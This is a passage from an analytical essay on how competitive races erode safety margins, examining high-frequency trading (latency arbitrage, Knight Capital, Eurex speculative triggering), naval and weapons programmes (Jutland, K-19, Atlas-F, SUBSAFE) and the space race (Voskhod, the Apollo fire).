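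Traders call this latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay between a firm's decision and the arrival of its order at the exchange. Firms in these races aim almost entirely to be faster than one another, since if they all became ten times as fast, each could expect to win as often as before.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, summarise an explanation that Budish published in 2015 with Peter Cramton and John Shim. In classic theories of trading, people profit from information that others lack, but in latency arbitrage somebody profits from news that everyone sees at the same time, because the exchange has to put one message first. If one of six equally fast firms has made an offer to sell, it tries to cancel while the other five try to buy, and its cancellation arrives first only one time in six. To cover its losses, the firm that makes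 offers has to leave a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, and investors pay for that gap whenever they trade.

Faster equipment does not improve these odds if everyone buys it, but a firm without it will lose nearly every race. Firms have therefore paid for microwave links between cities and for space on the rooftops of exchanges. As with the interview suits in Frank's example, much of this spending only keeps each firm level with the others.

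Ordinary market records leave out orders that fail, so researchers could see who won a race but not who lost. Aquilina and colleagues obtained all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel an order. They found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for each of the 100 largest companies. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races accounted for 22 per cent of the trading in those shares, and six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

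The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated from London to estimate that latency arbitrage is worth about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets.

With margins this small, a firm that would have won a race by 8 microseconds loses the whole prize if it runs a check that takes 10. A pension fund buying the same shares over an afternoon could run the check a thousand times and be delayed by only a hundredth of a second.

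### Where the checks are

An order in one of these races starts when a signal, such as a change in the price of a related share, reaches the trading firm's server. The server is usually in the same building as the exchange's computers. Every 100 miles of distance adds about a thousandth of a second, according to the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010). That is at least a hundred times the usual winning margin.

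When a trading firm's program generates an order, the order goes through up to three sets of checks before it reaches the matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers. The firm runs one set, its clearing broker runs another, and the exchange runs the last. The clearing broker guarantees the firm's trades, so it has to pay if the firm cannot.

| Who runs the check | What it can catch | Whose orders it delays |
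|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Orders that break the firm's own limits | The firm's own |
| Clearing broker | Orders that a customer could not pay for | Those of the broker's customers |
| Exchange | Very large orders, prices far from the market, floods of messages | Everyone's on that exchange, if the check is compulsory |

A compulsory check at the exchange applies to every firm, so it doesn't change which firm is first. A check by a firm or its broker can make that firm lose the race. But an exchange knows much less than the firm or its broker about how much risk the firm is taking. If a firm sells a huge number of shares on one stock exchange, that exchange cannot tell whether the firm has bought the same number elsewhere. Clark and Ranjan (2011) interviewed managers at five exchanges for *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* All five exchanges limited order size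 and message rate, but only one limited the amount of money a firm could trade.

Some trading firms did not check their own orders and relied entirely on the exchange's checks. One exchange let the firms that make standing offers set their own limits, and most chose limits so high that they gave no protection. Rasmussen described the same problem in hazardous industries, where people neglect one layer of protection without knowing the state of the others.

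### What trading firms admitted

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 exchanges, brokers, trading firms and other companies in the industry. *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) reported that most of the trading firms that had built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies than on others. The firms said they did this to reduce latency.

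A few firms also said they launched new strategies by altering old code and putting it into live use within minutes. One firm added more checks after an algorithm went out of control. Someone then corrected the faulty code but introduced a new fault, which caused a second incident.

Errant algorithms were more common than the researchers had expected. Two of the four clearing brokers that gave customers direct market access had experienced at least one, as had two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms (which trade with their own money) and every exchange. One exchange said they were extremely rare, another that they occurred a few times a year, and a third that out-of-control algorithms or obviously mistaken trades occurred every day in thinly traded options. These answers are hard to compare because there was no standard definition of an errant algorithm.

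The interviews are unusually direct evidence that competition on speed reduces safety margins, because the firms themselves said they ran fewer checks to be faster, and they had little to gain by admitting it. However, the sample was small and mostly American, and the researchers found no clear pattern in what caused algorithms to go wrong. The interviews therefore do not show that the strategies with fewer checks failed more often.

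In at least one earlier case, a firm lost money after removing a safeguard for speed. The futures broker MF Global lost $141.5 million in February 2008 when a rogue trader used a terminal intended for major customers. The Chicago Fed reported that the firm had removed trading limits to speed up trades, and that this was one of the failures in its risk systems.

Another incident that year shows how a check can hide a fault. Clark and Ranjan (2012), in *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, describe a trading firm that was selling itself to a competitor. As a test, the buyer asked the firm to switch off its risk controls near the close of trading. The controls had been blocking an unnoticed fault, and in about 40 seconds the system bought $17–18 million of securities. The firm could not provide the required collateral, so its clearing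 broker had to take over the positions.

### Requiring checks from everyone

Clearing brokers also competed on speed, because their customers did. Some let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without checks by the broker. Traders called this unfiltered or naked access. When the US stock market regulator, the SEC (2010), proposed a ban, it cited an estimate that naked access accounted for 38 per cent of daily US share trading.

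A broker that insisted on checks could lose business. One told Clark and Ranjan that customers had left it for competitors with lighter checks or none. That broker resembles the shipyard that keeps its tests while its rival skips them.

The SEC adopted the ban in November 2010 as part of its market access rule, and most of the rule took effect in July 2011. Before an order goes to an exchange, brokers must automatically check it and block it if it exceeds preset credit or capital limits or looks like a mistake. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself and cannot rely on a customer's assurance that the customer has its own.

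After the announcement, one broker gained customers who previously had naked access through a competitor. Since every broker would now have to run checks, some of these customers were choosing brokers for other reasons, such as connections to foreign exchanges. Two other brokers reported no effect on their business. These accounts are what one would expect when a rule applies to every broker, but they come from a few conversations held before the rule took effect.

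Under the rule, brokers can still compete for customers by running their checks faster than others. That is harmless if the checks are equally thorough. But the rule requires "reasonably designed" controls without specifying exactly what they must contain, and brokers warned that customers would move to whichever broker interpreted it most loosely. The Chicago Fed also thought strict limits in one country might drive trading firms to another.

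### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a year after the market access rule took effect, a faulty system at the broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes. The error cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) attributes the incident mainly to poor practice, although it has become a standard example of the dangers of fast trading.

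The system was a router that divided customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old feature, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could use a programme for small investors that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it in stages on eight servers, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

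On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the signal activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer stopped it. Knight's staff did not know where the fault was and removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies.

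The table lists the main failures in the SEC's account. The last column is a judgement about whether the missing precaution would have slowed Knight's orders.

| Failure | When | Missing precaution | Would it have slowed orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused code stayed on the servers | From 2003 | Deleting it | No |
| Knight moved the counter without retesting Power Peg | 2005 | A test | No |
| A technician missed a server | July 2012 | A second person's check | No |
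| Staff overlooked 97 automatic emails about the error | 1 August, before trading opened | Treating the emails as alerts | No |
| The router could trade beyond the firm's limits | Until 1 August | An automatic stop | Perhaps slightly |

Only the last precaution might have slowed Knight in a race. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The SEC does not say that Knight left out the connection to save time. The router was also handling small investors' orders, and the SEC does not say that Knight used it in races like those found in London.

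Haste may have contributed to the missed server. Knight had about four weeks between the SEC's approval of the exchange's programme on 3 July and the planned start of trading on 1 August. But the SEC did not cite time pressure as a cause in its order, and installing code in stages is normally a precaution. Even if Knight was hurrying, it may have been trying to meet a deadline rather than beat a rival.

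Speed most clearly affected the size of the loss, which averaged about $10 million a minute. A clerk sending orders by telephone could have made the same mistake, but somebody would have noticed before the clerk made 4 million trades.

Knight's case also shows that a common rule can achieve little if firms comply only on paper. Its staff had reviewed its controls in 2011 and decided they satisfied the market access rule, but the review mostly listed the existing controls and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Three months later, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. In 2013, the firm paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

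### How rare a disaster has to be

Knight bore most of its own loss, which should have given it a strong reason to be careful. That incentive may not be enough for firms that do race, as a rough calculation suggests. Suppose that each race is worth £2, or about $3 at the 2015 exchange rate, and that skipping a check turns an even chance of winning into a certainty. The firm then gains an average of $1.50 a race, so skipping the check pays as long as it causes a loss the size of Knight's less than once in about 300 million races.

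At the rate Aquilina and colleagues measured, trading in the shares of London's 100 largest companies would take more than twenty years to produce that many races. A firm cannot learn from its own experience whether the risk is one in 100 million or one in a billion, but it can count the races it loses every day. The firm may also have much less than $460 million, in which case its clearing broker would bear part of the loss.

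### Making it less valuable to be first

The market access rule requires firms to check their orders but does not reduce the reward for being first. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed removing most of that reward by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price.

In such an auction, a firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits only if news breaks in the last 10 microseconds before the exchange closes the batch. If news can arrive at any time, that happens once in 10,000 batches. Otherwise the rivals' orders reach the same batch, and the firms have to compete on price. The firm that made the original offer also has time to cancel it. A 10-microsecond check could lose a firm a typical London race, but it would hardly ever affect the outcome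 of a batch auction.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent. This would save about £5.30 of the just over £30 it costs to make a £100,000 trade outside the races. They calculated this from existing trades and did not observe a market that had switched to batch auctions. The figure also leaves out any benefit from more careful checking.

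Another approach is a speed bump, a short delay that an exchange imposes on incoming messages. If the delay is the same for every message, the fastest firm's message still arrives first. Some designs therefore delay only orders that would trade against an existing offer, to give the firm that made the offer time to cancel it. But investors can then rely less on the prices they see, because a firm may withdraw its offer while their order is waiting.

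Several exchanges have proposed speed bumps, including the London Metal Exchange in 2019, but regulators have not agreed on whether latency arbitrage needs a remedy. *The need for speed*, a 2025 article in the trade publication Global Trading, concluded that regulators had not fully reversed the trend towards faster trading.

### Orders that leave before the data arrive

By 2025, the fastest firms were starting to send orders before they had finished reading the news that prompted them. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) calls this speculative triggering and describes how it works at Eurex, the company's derivatives exchange.

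A message from the exchange about a trade or a new offer arrives as a stream of data. The first bits show only that something has happened. The next parts identify the group of products and then suggest the kind of event. The price and quantity can arrive up to 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) after the start. In the most actively traded products, about ten firms react within roughly 43 nanoseconds of the fastest time the exchange's equipment allows, so a firm that waited for the price could finish behind all of them.

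The exchange's network switches begin to forward a message before they have received all of it, so a firm gains by starting to send an order early. The first part of the order can hold a place in the queue while the firm is still reading. Some firms sent messages only to hold a place, which put a heavy load on the shared system.

Eurex responded in 2020 by creating an address for unwanted orders. A firm can begin to send an order, read more of the incoming message and, if the news is uninteresting, redirect the rest of the order to this address. The first switch then discards it. Deutsche Börse reports that the number of messages reaching its matching engines fell significantly. The change reduced the burden on others while still letting firms begin an order before they had complete data.

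Mosaic Finance, a trading firm in Paris, says that some of its competitors go further and send fragments of messages that escape the exchange's limits. Mosaic claims in Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* that the tactic saves 3.2 nanoseconds. It says that when it tried the tactic for ten days in 2024, the share of races it won in one product rose from 7 to 28 per cent. Mosaic estimates that it loses €75 million in revenue a year because of the practice, so it has an interest in the outcome of the dispute.

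Eurex disputes the allegations and says firms using speculative triggering do not break its rules. It later announced that from 20 April 2026 its limits would cover more kinds of network traffic. In Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* (2025), people in the industry called this in effect a ban on the fragments. Eurex described it as routine maintenance of its monitoring that did not prohibit speculative triggering.

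Like the students in the tile game, these firms commit on less information because a rival may be quicker. But they can still abandon an order while sending it. The dispute over speculative triggering is about fairness and the load on the network, and it is not evidence that the practice leads to more mistaken trades.

Some people in the industry think firms have become more careful since the Chicago Fed's interviews. Stephane Tyc, whose company McKay Brothers supplies fast connections to traders, told Global Trading that the past decade had been a "quiet success story" in which firms developed robust internal controls. He works closely with these firms and has seen their systems, but they are also his customers.

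## Arms races, weapons procurement and naval safety

Skipping a safety check in a navy puts crews at risk, whereas at a trading firm it mostly risks money. An accident during an arms race is good evidence that competition reduced safety only if the decision-makers had a rival in mind, they gave up an identifiable safety margin, and keeping that margin would have prevented or reduced the harm.

### The battlecruisers at Jutland

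On 31 May 1916 the British and German fleets met off the coast of Denmark in the only fleet battle of the First World War. Britain had 151 warships to Germany's 99 and kept control of the North Sea, but had more than twice as many casualties (Brooks, 2016, *The Battle of Jutland*). The British battlecruisers Indefatigable, Queen Mary and Invincible, large ships with heavy guns and fairly thin armour, blew up after only a few hits. About 3,300 men died on them, more than half of the British sailors killed in the battle.

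A battlecruiser stored its propellant, cordite, in magazines deep inside the hull, and hoists carried it up to the guns. British cordite came in silk bags that caught fire easily. Doors along the route could stop a flash in the turret from reaching the magazine, but they slowed the supply. According to *Battleship Design and Anti Flash*, a history of the ships' protection, British crews left doors open and stacked charges outside the magazines because they were obsessed with firing quickly.

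The navy reached a similar view of the explosions. The National Archives' *Private Navy Report on the Loss of the Indefatigable 1916* blames the way crews moved the charges. Bags in the handling room, the hoist and the turret had formed "a direct train of Cordite from the turret to the magazine". Historians long attributed the explosions more to the ships' thin armour. *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?* (Lambert, 1998) reopened the question. According to the summary in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, it concluded that the cause was stacking cordite in the turrets to fire faster.

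The crews had a rival in mind. After the earlier battle at Dogger Bank in January 1915, Ernle Chatfield, the captain of the battlecruiser Lion, wrote that rapid fire was essential because a ship was at a great disadvantage once the enemy's fire became heavier than its own. Firing quickly can also protect a ship, since a damaged enemy shoots back less, whereas a shipyard that skips its inspections gets no such protection.

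In late 1915 Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded the whole fleet, told Admiral Beatty, who commanded the battlecruisers, that the push for faster gunnery was "being carried to excess" (*Gunnery Performance*). Yet according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), both men at least tacitly accepted the dangerous handling of cordite.

The Germans had the same reason to hurry, but they added safeguards after a turret fire on their battlecruiser Seydlitz at Dogger Bank killed 120 men without setting off the magazine. They limited the amount of propellant that crews could stack in turrets and redesigned the doors. They did not give up on speed, and in the opening phase at Jutland they hit the British battlecruisers at least 22 times while taking six hits. The Germans had learned from the fire how close they were to the boundary of safe operation. Rasmussen thought people in hazardous work seldom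 see that boundary.

One British ship had made a similar change. Lion's chief gunner, Alexander Grant, limited the number of charges outside the magazines and kept the doors closed except when crews were passing cordite through. During the battle a shell started a fire in one of Lion's turrets that killed nearly everyone there, but the ship survived. Naval Gazing adds that Lion's crews could supply cordite faster than the guns could fire it, even while following every precaution. If so, the crews of the other ships had given up their safety margin without being able to fire any faster.

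However, Lion is only one ship, and its doors were not the only way it differed from the others. Grant had also replaced its deteriorating cordite, and the explosion blew off the turret's roof, which let some of the force escape.

### How much to blame on haste

The ships' design also made them vulnerable. Queen Mary displaced 27,000 tons, of which 3,900 were armour, while the smaller Seydlitz had 5,200 tons of armour. The Germans, unlike the British, kept their charges in brass cases. British cordite also became less stable as it aged. These weaknesses would have been dangerous even if every crew had closed its doors.

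The publisher's summary of *The Autobiography of Chief Gunner Alexander Grant* (Grant, 2024) describes careless handling of ammunition throughout the fleet, including the battleships. None of the battleships blew up, perhaps because they had thicker armour or because German shells hit most of them less often. Invincible and Queen Mary were reputed to have the fastest gunners in the navy, which fits the idea that haste was to blame. But two ships are too few to show a pattern, and Indefatigable did not have that reputation.

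Poor tactics exposed the battlecruisers to more fire than necessary. Beatty had four fast battleships with him but went into action before they could join. Brooks thinks Indefatigable and Queen Mary would most probably have survived if all ten British ships had concentrated on the five German battlecruisers.

After the battle, the navy quickly enforced its magazine rules and put flashtight doors back. Beatty and Jellicoe still looked for other explanations, according to Naval Gazing. They had an interest in blaming thin armour rather than careless handling, which reflected badly on their command.

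Jutland is therefore a strong case of people giving up protection to outdo a rival, and that choice probably contributed to the explosions. It is harder to say how many of the three ships would have survived with their doors closed, given the state of their armour and cordite. The German changes show that a navy could compete on speed of fire and still improve its protection.

### K-19

The gun crews at Jutland were trying to fire faster than an enemy who was shooting at them, while the builders of the Soviet submarine K-19 were competing with shipyards on another continent. In the late 1950s the United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons and was preparing to send Polaris missile submarines to sea. *The Widowmaker*, a history in the US National Security Agency's *Cryptologic Almanac*, describes K-19 as part of the Soviet effort to catch up.

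Workers laid down the submarine K-19 on 17 October 1958 and launched it less than six months later. The navy commissioned it in November 1960. In February 1961 one of its reactors lost pressure and nobody could explain why, but K-19 still joined a large exercise that summer. On 4 July a pipe in a reactor's cooling system burst. The designers had put the pipe where nobody could reach it, so the crew improvised another way to cool the reactor while radiation leaked into the submarine. Eight men died and about two dozen others were injured.

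Accounts differ on how the cooling failed. Some blame a pump instead of a pipe, and 19FortyFive, a military affairs website, attributes the leak to a faulty weld. A faulty weld could result from haste, but also from poor training or bad luck.

The evidence that competition caused these faults is weaker than K-19's reputation suggests. We Are The Mighty's *This cursed Soviet submarine nearly caused a nuclear disaster* reports that the captain, Nikolai Zateyev, called the submarine unfit for service when the navy accepted it and blamed the rush to catch up with the Americans. He was in a good position to know, but the Soviet authorities kept the accident secret until 1990, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize* (2006) notes, so outsiders could not examine the evidence while it was fresh.

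The decision to sail after the unexplained loss of pressure is the clearest sign of a thin safety margin. A reactor with an unexplained fault might have several things wrong with it, and finding out takes time. But the February fault may have been unrelated to the one in July, and the navy may have sent K-19 to sea because the submarine was due to take part in an exercise. The Soviet Union's race with the United States also does not establish why a particular designer put a pipe out of reach.

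### Missiles that went on alert before they worked well

American missile builders were also in a hurry, and they used a method called concurrency. In the 1950s, the term meant overlapping nearly every part of a programme, not only testing and production. From October 1954, planners kept a calendar of decision dates for the missile's parts, the test sites and crew training, so that each would be ready when the programme needed it (Air & Space Forces Magazine). The Thor missile entered development in December 1955, and the Air Force deployed it in June 1959.

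*Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, attributes the acceleration of the missile programmes to Soviet progress in space.

The Atlas-F, one of the missiles this effort produced, stood upright in an underground silo with its kerosene fuel on board. Before a launch, the crew had to fill it with liquid oxygen at minus 297 degrees Fahrenheit and raise it to the surface on a lift. Liquid oxygen can make dirt or grease burn fiercely, so a small leak or a contaminated valve could destroy the silo.

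Four Atlas-F missiles exploded during practice loadings between June 1963 and May 1964. Simpson's *LOX and RP-1* (2006) describes the causes, drawing largely on a Senate hearing. The last column of the table is a judgement based on his account.

| Explosion | What went wrong | Could more testing before deployment have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Walker base, June 1963 | Contaminated oxygen or a broken bolt in a filter probably started a fire | Perhaps, since the Air Force did not yet require crews to test the oxygen for contamination |
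| Walker base, February 1964 | Fuel leaked, and a commander switched off power to the cooling and fire-fighting pumps | Probably, since the investigators found design faults in a drain line and the wiring |
| Walker base, March 1964 | The lift stuck, and the crew kept a valve closed until pressure forced it open; the cold oxygen broke the lift's cables | Perhaps, since all seven earlier exercises at the site had failed |
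| Altus base, May 1964 | A misaligned connection probably leaked oxygen, and the fire-fighting system failed | Probably not, since the contractor had found the misalignment and recorded it as corrected |

Every explosion destroyed the missile and made the silo unusable, but none injured anyone. Simpson does not blame concurrency, but he reports what one would expect from it, that the Air Force had to begin major modifications shortly after the missiles entered service to correct their early shortcomings.

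Competition also interrupted the testing directly. Most units had just begun their loading exercises when the Cuban Missile Crisis broke out in October 1962. The Air Force put every Atlas and Titan missile it could on alert and did not resume the test programme until the end of the year. Shortly before the crisis, the contractor had handed over the site that would be the first to explode, and nobody exercised its missile again until the day of the accident.

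The Air Force kept one safety margin despite this competitive pressure. It did not allow a missile to have fuel, oxygen and a nuclear warhead on board together during an exercise, so Atlas crews removed the warhead before loading the oxygen. This took time and left the missile off alert, but it meant that none of the four explosions involved a nuclear weapon. The Air Force kept this precaution against the worst outcome while it was still discovering that it needed to check the oxygen.

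### What concurrency costs

The Atlas-F explosions come from a single programme, so they cannot show whether concurrency usually makes weapons worse. Glass compared fourteen American weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s, including missiles, helicopters, a tank and a fighter aircraft.

He measured concurrency as the share of the initial field-testing period that managers scheduled for after production approval. If testing was to last twelve months and managers planned to approve production after three, concurrency was 75 per cent. He compared each weapon's unit cost with the original plan, leaving out changes due to inflation or the number ordered. He expressed any delay as a share of the planned development time. The table shows the averages.

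| Level of concurrency | Testing left until after production approval | Unit cost as a share of plan | Delay as a share of planned time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (4 weapons) | 79% | 288% | 49% |
| Medium (5 weapons) | 45% | 233% | 71% |
| Low (5 weapons) | 15% | 193% | 59% |

Costs rose more in the more concurrent programmes, but the relationship was weak. Concurrency accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in cost growth, and with only fourteen weapons, a pattern that weak could easily be due to chance. The high average in the most concurrent group depends heavily on the Copperhead artillery shell, which cost more than five times as much as planned. Without it, the group's average falls to 208 per cent, below that of the medium group. Concurrency explained almost none of the variation in delay.

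An earlier review had a similar result. In 1977 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined 62 programmes from 1940 onwards and found no correlation between concurrency and success in meeting cost, schedule or performance goals.

These results help correct the impression given by the famous failures, but Glass could include only weapons that had reached the armed forces. That left out DIVAD, an anti-aircraft gun that entered production well before its tests were complete. The tests then raised doubts about whether it worked, and the programme ended in 1985 after the Army had bought 146 guns.

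The figures for delay also compare each weapon with its own schedule, not with the time it would have taken without concurrency. A programme with an ambitious schedule can finish a year late and still deliver sooner than a more cautious one that finishes on time. The Pershing I missile met its most important goals without large cost increases or delays, even though the Army approved production more than two years before field testing began.

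Glass did not count accidents, and cost is a poor substitute for accident counts. When testers find a fault after production has started, the manufacturer has to redesign the weapon and modify those already built, which raises the cost. A programme that left the same fault in place would look cheaper but be more dangerous.

### Who wants the weapon sooner

Even in an arms race, weapons programmes may hurry for reasons other than the enemy's progress. Glass notes that managers may use concurrency to make up for earlier delays, or to ensure they are still in charge when the weapon arrives. Contractors may favour it because it gets the government to commit money to production sooner.

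In the 1960s the Pentagon began to award single fixed-price contracts for both development and production, which gave contractors a reason to shorten development. It also moved the C-5 cargo aircraft's planned entry into service from 1972 to 1969. In July 1969, six months after the Air Force had agreed to buy a second batch, cracks appeared in the wings, and the repair was expensive. Glass attributes the pressure on development to the contract and the new date, and mentions no competing Soviet aircraft.

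Experiences like this led the Pentagon to change its policy repeatedly. In 1969 Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard complained that "production had been started before engineering development was finished" in one programme after another, and he introduced a policy of testing prototypes first, known as "fly before buy". By 1977 the Defense Science Board thought weapons were taking too long and recommended more overlap between development and production. After problems with DIVAD and the B-1B bomber, a commission led by Packard recommended prototypes again. Congress also prohibited major programmes from going beyond low-rate production until they had completed initial field tests.

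That law applies equally to all American contractors. None can win a full production order by skipping the tests, though they can begin building small numbers before testing ends. But the law does not slow foreign rivals, so the case for an exception grows stronger whenever officials believe the country is falling behind.

The emphasis has since moved back towards speed. In November 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an overhaul of weapons buying that prioritised fast delivery. Armed forces can have good reasons for this, since troops waiting for a better weapon may be in danger. But cancelling a test to avoid an obvious delay can leave a fault that does not appear for years.

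Glass suggested that the Pentagon prepare a second plan, with as little overlap as possible, for important programmes with a great deal of concurrency. Without one, officials accept the risk without knowing how much time the overlap is expected to save. Congress could compare the two plans and decide whether the months saved were worth the risk.

### How SUBSAFE survived the Cold War

The US Navy made its submarines safer during the same arms race. When Thresher sank in April 1963, several protections failed in turn. Sullivan told Congress that, according to the navy's best reconstruction, the engine room flooded and the crew could not reach the equipment to stop the flooding. Salt spray caused short circuits, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system froze and blocked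 the pipes.

Thresher does not pass the first test for a case of competition. The shipyard limited its inspection of the pipe joints to avoid delaying the vessel, but Sullivan mentions no Soviet submarine that it was trying to beat. The navy's response is more informative, because the navy added work to every submarine at a time when it badly wanted more of them.

After USS Thresher sank in 1963, the US Navy immediately restricted how deep all its submarines could dive, and it created SUBSAFE less than two months after the loss. By the end of the year it had issued the certification rules, which cover a submarine's design, materials, construction and testing. Separate programmes cover fires, weapons and the reactor, so the strictest paperwork applies only where a failure could flood the boat or stop it from surfacing.

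Certification continues after a submarine leaves the yard. If workers open a certified system, for example to replace a valve, they must record beforehand what they will do and which standards apply. The people who authorise, perform and check the work all sign for it, and the navy keeps the evidence for the life of the submarine. Auditors inspect individual submarines before sea trials, and visit shipyards and offices to see whether people are following the procedures. Senior managers and designers often join the sea trials, which gives them a personal reason to care about the quality of the work.

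The navy also separated control of the schedule from control of the standards. A programme manager is responsible for cost and delivery but cannot relax a technical requirement to meet a deadline. Only an independent technical authority can approve an exception, and it must first identify the risk and discuss it with the programme manager and the safety office.

The navy lost one submarine outside combat in SUBSAFE's first forty years. At the earlier rate of loss, it would have lost about thirteen. NAVSEA, the navy command that runs the programme, has since repeated that no certified submarine has been lost. SUBSAFE may not account for all of the improvement, but its rules did not stop the United States from competing.

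The rules were probably easier to keep because the navy was the only customer for its submarines. It could require the same work from every shipyard, and no yard could win an order by doing less. The navy's long lead probably helped too. Its Polaris submarines went to sea in the early 1960s, while the Soviet navy, whose shipbuilders were trying to catch up when they built K-19, did not have an equivalent until 1970. Several of the models predict that a competitor that far ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

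Some of the time spent on inspections also improved the American navy's position against the Soviet Union, because a navy has an advantage if it can trust its submarines to dive deep. After Thresher sank, the depth restriction made every American submarine less capable until the navy understood what had gone wrong.

Sullivan did not attribute the complacency of the mid-1980s to Soviet competition. The navy ordered a full review in 1984 and set up an independent office to audit the work in September 1985. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger a few months later gave the review more urgency.

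## The space race and crewed flight

Much of the value of an early space flight lay in being first, whereas a submarine that enters service second is still useful. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person in 1961. President Kennedy then set the United States the goal of landing people on the Moon before the end of the decade. Both countries later took large risks with their crews, usually under pressure from both a rival's progress and a target date.

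### Three men in a one-man capsule

In early 1964 NASA was preparing to fly Gemini, a two-seat spacecraft that could change orbit and stay up for two weeks. The rival Soviet spacecraft, Soyuz, would not be ready that year. Instead, according to *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000), the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, received an order in February to adapt Vostok, a capsule he had built for one person, into a ship called Voskhod that would carry three before the end of the year.

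Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general who oversaw the cosmonauts, gave two reasons in his diary: Soyuz was late, and the Americans might overtake them. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. Korolev's deputy recalled a telephone call from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, while Khrushchev's son said that Korolev had thought of it himself. Siddiqi suspects that somebody in the party or government gave the order, but doubts the evidence that it was Khrushchev. The history website RussianSpaceWeb calls the Khrushchev version a "popular legend".

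The designers left out the spacesuits because three men wearing them would not fit in the capsule. They also removed the ejection seat, the cosmonaut's means of escape if the rocket failed, and the escape rocket that could have replaced it was not ready. The designers wrote that it would be "difficult" to rescue the crew in the first 25 to 44 seconds after launch. Siddiqi thinks "impossible" would have been more accurate. Konstantin Feoktistov, the designer who got a seat on the flight, recalled that he and his colleagues had argued for waiting for Soyuz, but stopped when Korolev offered a seat to an engineer from the design bureau.

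Voskhod also had protections that Vostok lacked. It carried a second braking engine, because the air would last only a day and a stranded crew would have died long before the capsule fell out of orbit by itself. Small rockets softened the landing. Designers had already planned many of these additions for longer Vostok flights, so the work was less hurried than Western historians have tended to think.

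The engineers had no spare capsule for a parachute test, so they had to use one from their museum that had already been in space. In September its parachute failed to deploy, and the capsule crashed. Korolev's team postponed the launch to fix the fault. They flew an uncrewed Voskhod on 6 October. Six days later, Voskhod 1 took off with three men aboard, and it landed safely the next day.

Soviet officials timed the Voskhod flight to beat the American Gemini programme. The flight was not tied to an anniversary, and officials who had wanted it in August accepted October. Gemini did not carry a crew until March 1965, so they could have waited several more months and still been first, though they had no way to be sure of that. Siddiqi thinks the project set back the Soviet crewed programme by about two years, which further delayed Soyuz.

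### The Apollo fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch at Cape Kennedy when fire broke out in their Apollo capsule. They died before anyone could open it. NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, from the board that reviewed the accident, describes a cabin full of pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure. The cabin held over five times as much oxygen as the same volume of ordinary air.

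The cabin also held a lot of flammable material, some close to wiring. The Board never identified the exact source of the fire but thought an electrical arc most likely. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut until the cabin burst. Nobody had classed the rehearsal as hazardous, and no fire, rescue or medical team was standing by.

Some of the findings suggest that the programme was rushed. The contractor delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and a further 623 engineering orders followed. The staff received 209 pages of revised procedures the evening before the test and four more pages that morning. The Board concluded that these revisions left people too little time to learn the procedure but did not contribute to the accident. It criticised the management of the programme and the relations between NASA's centres and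 the contractor, but did not mention the schedule or the Soviet Union in its findings.

American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter from a NASA history, has better evidence of schedule pressure. An earlier NASA review found that the contractor, North American Aviation, had missed so many deadlines that NASA had to reschedule all of Apollo. The astronauts asked for 45 improvements, including a new hatch. North American acted on 39 and left the other six for later spacecraft. The new hatch was presumably among those six, since the capsule that burned had the old one.

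The use of pure oxygen is harder to blame on haste. NASA had used it in all its earlier crewed spacecraft because a single gas needs lighter and simpler equipment than a mixture. A Senate committee report thought that this long history of using oxygen successfully had made people overconfident.

Kennedy chose his deadline because of the race, but once he had set it, NASA could fall behind schedule whatever the Soviet Union did. The missed deadlines and postponed changes fit pressure from that deadline, and the Board traced none of them to a particular Soviet flight.

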